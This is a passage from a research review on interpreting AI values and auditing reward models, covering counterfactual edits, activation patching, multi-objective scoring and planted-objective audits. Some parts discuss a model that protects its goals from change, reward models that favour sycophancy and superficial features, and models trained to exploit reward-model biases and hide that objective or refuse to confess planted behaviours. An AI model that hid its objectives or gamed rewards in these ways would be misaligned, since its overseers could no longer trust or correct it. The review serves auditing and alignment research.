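Later checkpoints might simply recall the documents better. In ten of the coding tests, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents in about 11% of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with about 1% for the early one. When the researchers counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still very probably grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tests, so the control is weak.

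The documents for one party might also be more believable than those for another. That could bias a single result, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew across checkpoints that all trained on the same documents. More fundamentally, the training may change more than the intended beliefs. Both sets of honesty documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, possibly because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly compare the models' other behaviour before and after this training.

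Even a clean result from this method wouldn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or wants to avoid changes to its goals until it can pursue something else. A further experiment could lead the model to believe that the grader's scores no longer affect anything. A model that wants approval for its own sake should still try to please the grader, while one that wants only to protect its goals should stop.

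### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

All of these methods can mistake poor decisions for unusual values. Abels and colleagues try to estimate both at once, using the three games described earlier. Leaving out a constant, their formula for the value of an outcome is

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + v × environmental benefit

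Here m is the weight on money, a is the partner's share of that weight, q measures dislike of unequal payoffs, and v is the weight on the environment. The weights m, |q| and v add up to 1.

Five more numbers describe how a model turns these values into moves: how reliably it picks the better move, how steeply it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it moves at random. Each combination of values and these five numbers gives a probability for every move in the data. Abels and colleagues use Bayes' rule to find the most credible combinations, those that predict the moves well and seemed plausible before the data were considered.

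A small contribution to a shared fund might mean that a model cares little about its partner, discounts future benefits or doesn't plan ahead. To help separate these explanations, the researchers varied the number of rounds, the stakes, the starting wealth and the partner's strategy across 500 scenarios per game. They also told the model its partner's strategy, because a wrong guess about the partner could look like selfishness.

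In the last round there is nothing left to plan for, yet the models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the separate choice tests implied. Poor planning therefore can't fully explain why they seemed more generous in those tests than in the games.

Abels and colleagues also gave the models instructions describing 23 sets of priorities, and compared the estimates with the instructions. The correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across the games. But when the models were told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on it was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or the formulas may describe play in that game poorly. Estimating values and habits together did predict new scenarios better than assuming the models had exactly the instructed priorities, even when the researchers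 fitted the habits in both cases.

The extra information comes from the list of permitted mistakes and from the starting probabilities, which are higher for explanations with few mistakes. Under the formula, a model can choose carelessly but can't systematically prefer whatever it values least, which excludes the reversed explanation from the outset. This assumption is weaker than perfect rationality, and bad predictions can be evidence against it. But good predictions can't prove that the division between values and mistakes is right, and Abels and colleagues accept that their method doesn't separate the two uniquely.

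### Using these methods on a reward model

A tester can give a reward model any prompt and response and see which responses it scores higher. The tester therefore has nearly all the freedom that Amin and Singh's researcher needs. The difficulty is choosing prompts for which rival interpretations predict different scores.

Adding information to the prompt can help separate rival interpretations. Suppose a user writes that the Great Fire of London happened in 1660 and asks for confirmation. One response agrees, while another corrects the date to 1666. If a reward model prefers the first, it may reward agreement, or it may have failed to recognise the error. The tester could add an encyclopedia entry with the correct date to the prompt and score both responses again. If the ranking reverses, a failure to recognise the error is the better explanation; otherwise, agreement is, provided the model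 uses the entry. The tester can check this with prompts in which the user expresses no opinion, by seeing whether the entry raises the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one.

Yamin and colleagues' method needs a system that can state a probability, so it suits a judge better than a network that outputs only a score. A tester could ask a judge how likely a response is to contain an error and, in a separate conversation, whether it prefers that response to a vaguer but safer one. If the judge acts on the probabilities it states, its choices would show how much usefulness it gives up for a lower risk of error.

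Training a reward model on documents that plant beliefs could help to show whether it rewards true claims or claims that annotators believe. One set of documents would describe claim A as true but unpopular and claim B as false but popular, and another set would swap them. A model that rewards truth should score A higher after the first set and B higher after the second, while one that rewards popular opinion should do the reverse. None of these studies tried this, and the extra training might disturb the layer that produces the score.

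Joint estimation is more useful for annotators than for a reward model that scores whole responses, because such a model has no rounds to plan for. A developer could estimate both how well each annotator spots errors and how much they value accuracy and agreement. Including fact-checks in some comparisons would help separate the annotators' skill from their values. If annotators stop choosing agreeable but wrong responses once they see the fact-checks, the developer has good reason to train on those informed choices. A reward model trained on the earlier choices may have learned to reward agreement, even though the annotators never valued it.

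## Can edited responses or internal activations show which values are at work?

Editing a response can show whether a reward model's score depends on a particular feature, such as accuracy or agreement with the user. Coherence checks can't show this, because scores can be consistent with each other whatever features produced them. Examining a reward model's internal activations can help find which parts of the model produce a score, but has so far revealed less about which features raise the score.

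R1, from an earlier section, gives accuracy three times the weight of agreement, and R2 does the opposite. Suppose a user says they loved a film and asks when it came out. A response that gives the right year and shares the user's enthusiasm scores 2 under both. If a researcher changes only the year, to a wrong one, the score falls by 1.5 under R1 but only 0.5 under R2. Researchers call the edited response a counterfactual because its score shows what the original would have scored if one feature had been different.

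In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the responses in a preference dataset for desired and undesired features, then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to a reward model's score. The scores rose with desired features but were also sensitive to undesired ones. But regression on unedited responses can't separate the effects of features that always appear together, as accuracy and agreement did in the training pairs for R1 and R2. Editing a response can create a case where one feature appears without the other.

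### Edits that change two things at once

It is hard to change one feature of a response without changing others. Suppose a researcher tests whether a reward model favours politeness by editing "The deadline was Friday" to "Thanks for asking! I'm afraid the deadline was Friday". If the score rises, the model may favour politeness, or it may favour length, since the response has gone from four words to nine. The researcher can't cut five words to restore the original length without removing either the polite phrasing or the answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats perfect edits of text as intractable and uses approximations written by a language model instead.

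Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting every response twice. They noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when told to change only some other feature. To see how much this could mislead, they chose a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6, as if an opening vowel lowered the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel made no difference.

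This correction works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions, as when it fixes typos. It doesn't remove differences in length, because a rewriter adds words to make a reply polite and removes them to make it blunt. The polite rewrite is still longer, so the comparison still mixes politeness with length.

In real reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length when they rewrote responses twice than when they simply compared long and short responses. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. But Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that length bias persists in five high-quality reward models, along with biases towards overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A developer would therefore have to test the particular reward model in use.

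### Training a model to propose explanations

The edits described so far test features that a researcher has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose the features. This explainer receives a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the reward model scored higher. It suggests behaviours that might explain the difference, such as answering the question before giving context.

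A second language model tests each suggestion by editing both responses. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that one's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower that one's score. He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, then to prefer explanations that passed both tests over ones that did not.

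They compared it with GPT-4o and with contrastive explanations, a method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024. That method picks attributes such as clarity from a fixed list and edits responses to see whether the reward model's preference changes. The table gives the range of results across three reward models, each tested on 300 new pairs.

| Source of explanations | Both edits moved the score as predicted | Explanation fitted the higher-scoring response better |
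|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| RewardExplainer | 38–48% | 82–92% |

Edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time. RewardExplainer did clearly better than that, but more than half of its explanations still failed at least one test. The last column shows how often a language-model judge, after reading an explanation, picked the higher-scoring response as the better fit. The explainer already knew which response had scored higher, so a high figure shows only that it described a real difference in the right direction. That difference may not have caused the score.

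Even an explanation that passes both tests can be doubtful. One user asked, "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scoring response rambled about mammals and seemed to say that cattle have wings. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but this edit made the response clearer about the facts as well as more direct. Moving the answer to the end of the higher-scoring response lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. This second edit is the better test of directness because that response was correct throughout, but it changed the score only about half as much.

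Another example is more relevant to values. A user wanted the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One response worked through numbered steps to v = 24, and the other just gave v = 4. Both were wrong, but the reward model scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. Removing the steps from the first lowered its score by 3.6, and adding steps to the second raised its score by 1.3. For this pair at least, the score depended heavily on the appearance of step-by-step work.

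### From explanations to biases

He and colleagues gathered the explanations for 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and identified six habits that it seemed to reward without good reason. These were padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, raising side topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty.

The edits can show that a habit raises the score, but not that it is a bias. GPT-5.5 helped decide which habits had little to do with quality, and someone with different priorities might sort them differently. A stated level of confidence is useful if it is well founded, but the response in the paper's example claims "80–90% confidence" when nothing in the prompt supports that figure.

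To reduce the biases, He and colleagues added such habits to responses that people had rejected, then retrained reward models to keep scoring the responses people had chosen higher. As a control, they retrained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model resists superficial features.

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
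|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of each gain. On a second test of bias, the targeted data had a clearer advantage for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. General accuracy rose or fell by less than two points. The extra gains suggest the explanations identified habits the scores depended on.

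Automated searches can also find features that few researchers would think to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine possible biases, and found that a leading reward model often favoured responses with redundant spacing. But these searches are limited to features that someone can describe in words and a rewriter can add or remove. If a score depends on a pattern that has no name, the search may instead identify the most similar named feature as the cause.

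### Following a score through the network

Looking inside the network might avoid the need for edits, and the last step of a reward model is simple enough to make this attractive. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

r = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Each component of the network adds something to h, so the score is also a sum of the components' contributions, a breakdown researchers call attribution. If w is (2, −1), a component that adds (1, 0) to h contributes 2 to the score, and one that adds (1, 3) contributes 2 − 3 = −1.

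A component can also affect the score indirectly, when later components use its output, and attribution doesn't measure this. Activation patching measures the whole effect. Researchers replace a component's output with the output it gave for a different response, rerun the rest of the network and measure how much the score changes.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) applied both methods to two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. By attribution, the last layer contributed most consistently. Its feed-forward block, one of the two main components in each layer, was among the top ten components for at least 192 of every 200 pairs. Nadaf then ranked all 64 components by each method and calculated how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

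| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

Four of the six correlations are negative, including all three that are statistically significant. Each comes from a single pair of responses, so the exact figures may differ for other pairs, but these results give no evidence that attribution can replace patching. For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block had the largest attribution, at 5.6 points, yet replacing its output hardly changed the score. Replacing the first feed-forward block's output changed the score by 30 points.

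Nadaf attributes this to other paths through the network, which can compensate for a change to a late component but not for damage to an early one. Compensation can't fully explain the result for the last block, because only a normalising step comes after it. That block may add about the same amount to both responses. The 30-point effect also doesn't show that the first layer contains the model's representation of helpfulness, because the swap combines one response's words with early processing of another's, a state that no real response would produce.

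Nadaf also looked for activation directions that correspond to concepts, and added them to the network one at a time. In Skywork, adding "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, but adding "hedging" also raised it, by 0.71. The model might reward both, or the two directions might share something else, such as more elaborate wording, since their names come only from the examples used to define them.

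Detecting a feature in the activations is weaker evidence. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, like the utility probes described earlier, to recognise six qualities from a network's activations. With one reward model built on Llama 3.1, the classifiers averaged 79.6% accuracy on the easier version of the test. But each classifier learns its own weights, separate from w, so it can detect a feature that the score ignores. For example, if w is (2, −1), a feature that adds (1, 2) to h changes the score by 2 − 2 = 0, but a classifier could still detect it.

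Changing the final weights gives more direct evidence. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts only these weights, to make the score depend less on features such as length and confidence. Across five reward models, this raised results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Fein and colleagues found that similar simple linear corrections work for some biases but not others, so the final weights can't explain everything that raises a score.

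### Scores that come with labels

A developer could instead build a reward model that scores named qualities. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one called ArmoRM. It gives each response 19 scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small second network sets the weight of each score for a given prompt. Safety can then count for more in a question about explosives than in one about algebra. However, the scores didn't measure separate qualities. Most were highly correlated with verbosity, and the developers had to subtract a multiple of the verbosity score to correct for this.

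An informal audit tested whether each score measures the quality it is named after. It used 800 ordinary pairs, in which annotators had chosen the more helpful or less harmful response, and targeted pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The responses in each targeted pair differed by at least 2 points on one quality and by no more than 1 on the others. The table shows how often each score was higher for the chosen response in the ordinary pairs, and for the response with more of the named quality in the targeted pairs.

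| ArmoRM score | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The ordinary pairs are a poor test of the labels. A perfect measure of verbosity would get a low figure on them if people preferred shorter answers, and a refusal can be the less harmful response without being the more helpful one. On the targeted pairs, the verbosity score measures verbosity well, but the helpfulness score is only a moderate guide to helpfulness. Four other scores identified the more helpful response 71% to 72% of the time, slightly more often than the helpfulness score did.

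The good results for these five scores mainly show that they carry over to similar ratings, because ArmoRM's developers trained them on an earlier HelpSteer dataset with the same five qualities. The audit also uses names for several of the other 14 scores, such as "engagement" and "depth", that aren't in the developers' list, so its results for those scores don't show whether the developers' labels are accurate.

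### Planting the answer

Except in artificial cases like the vowel test, nobody knows in advance what a reward model favours, so a plausible explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing. Auditors of language models have the same difficulty. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* explains that after an audit of Claude Opus 4, it was unclear whether the auditors had missed anything.

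Researchers can plant an objective in a model and test whether others find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases of reward models and to conceal that objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on access to the training data, and that the team without it failed. An outsider examining a company's reward model would usually lack that access too.

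In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours across 56 language models and trained the models not to confess to them. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour about 37% of the time, with up to ten guesses. Tools that generated varied prompts raised this above 50%, while tools that examined activations helped mainly on easier targets. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that audits of a model's outputs were more successful the more often the model stated its planted clinical bias (correlation 0.79). A reward model that returns only a number can't reveal a bias in conversation, so its auditors would lack this evidence.

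Success on planted values may also exaggerate how well a method would find natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted seven training methods so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, but how easily tools could find a quirk in the activations still varied widely with the method. Quirks mixed into a model's normal preference training, which is closer to how a real bias would arise, were often among the hardest to find.

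In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained separate reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. They found neurons that promoted each objective, but the two objectives also shared many neurons, which had a disproportionate influence. Switching off a shared neuron would therefore not show which of the two values had produced a score.

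In a stricter test, researchers would train two copies of one reward model on the same ordinary comparisons, adding a few pairs that teach one copy to favor accuracy over agreement and the other to do the reverse. A second group, without access to the training data, would then try to identify each copy from its activations or its scores on edited responses. The edited responses should resemble those the models normally score, since a reward model might give an obviously doctored response a low score for reasons unrelated to either value.
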